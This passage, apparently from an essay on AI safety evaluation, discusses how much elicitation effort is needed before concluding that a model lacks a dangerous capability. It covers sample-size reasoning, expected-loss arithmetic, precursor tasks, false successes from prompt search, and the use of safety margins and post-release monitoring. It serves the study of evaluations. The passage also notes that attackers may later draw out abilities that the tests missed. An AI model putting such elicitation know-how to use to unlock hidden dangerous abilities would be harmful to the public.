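| International Network | Enough for the purpose of the test | Testers should weigh thoroughness against cost |

None of these sources specifies how many failures justify calling an ability absent. The International Network comes closest to explaining why, since it says the right amount of work depends on what the tester wants to know.

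Outsiders cannot easily tell how far developers meet such standards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the Code's wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that Anthropic used flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, reported whether any of five attempts succeeded. Five attempts give better evidence than one, but five failures on a single question rule out only success rates above about 45 per cent. Failures on many such questions are stronger evidence.

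METR's (2025) outline for developers' own safety frameworks, based partly on the Code, combines state-of-the-art elicitation with safety margins. A developer with a margin adds safeguards before a model's score reaches the level the developer considers dangerous, to allow for some ability that the tests failed to bring out.

### Why safety decisions need more effort

In a scientific comparison, wrongly denying an ability is about as bad as wrongly crediting one, and a later experiment can correct either mistake. But a developer that wrongly concludes that a model can't help build a weapon may publish the model's weights, which can't be undone.

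How much testing is justified before concluding that a capacity is absent depends on the harm that missing it would cause. As a rough example, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability that the tests have missed, and a further month of elicitation would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If releasing such a model would cause €1 billion of harm, the extra month prevents an expected loss of €10 million (0.02 × 0.5 × €1 billion), so it would be worth doing even if it cost several million. The same doubt about a model's grasp of grammar would justify very little extra testing, because a mistake would do much less harm.

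Small success rates matter more in safety decisions than in psychology. A psychologist can usually ignore a success rate of one in a thousand, but people who want to misuse a model can expect about ten successes if they make 10,000 attempts. They also have longer to improve their methods than the testers had. According to the AI Security Institute, research suggests that elicitation can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would. A model that falls slightly short of a dangerous level at release may therefore reach it later with no change to its weights.

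Evaluators can reduce the work by testing for easier *precursor* abilities, which a model should develop before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes an approach in which evaluators identify these precursors, design tasks that measure them, and halt development or release if the model ever succeeds. A model that fails the easier tasks by a wide margin is unlikely to have the dangerous ability, so the elicitation need not be perfect. But this assumes that the evaluators chose the right precursors, and that enough time and computing power separate a precursor from the full ability for evaluators to notice the precursor first.

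### The case against unlimited elicitation

More elicitation is not always better, because it uses money, computing power and skilled people that could go into building safeguards or testing other risks. Independent evaluators often have small budgets, and the International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

Long searches also produce false successes. If a tester tries 200 equally good prompts on 100 questions, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the highest-scoring prompt will get about 64 per cent by chance. The tester has to try that prompt on new questions to find out whether it is better than the others. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, so if testers were allowed unlimited fine-tuning, they could conclude that very few capacities were absent.

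The strongest objection, which Macphail also faced, is that one can say "better elicitation might have worked" after any failure. An opponent of a model's release could use this argument to reject every reassuring test, and a company could use it to defend the claim that its model has an ability it has never shown. METR tries to avoid making its example protocol overly conservative for a similar reason, because a test that no model could pass would not help anyone decide which models are safe.

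Bitterman's method suggests that people who doubt a negative result should name a condition they think would change it, such as a longer token allowance or a particular tool, and explain why. The testers can then try it. If the doubters can't name one, a scientific claim that the capacity is absent can stand until somebody does.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't so easily dismiss the possibility that it has the capacity under conditions no one has specified, because attackers may discover those conditions later. Repeating the same tests would do little to reduce that risk. A safety margin and close monitoring after release would help more, as would keeping the weights private, because the developer could then withdraw the model if someone found a prompt that elicited the capacity.
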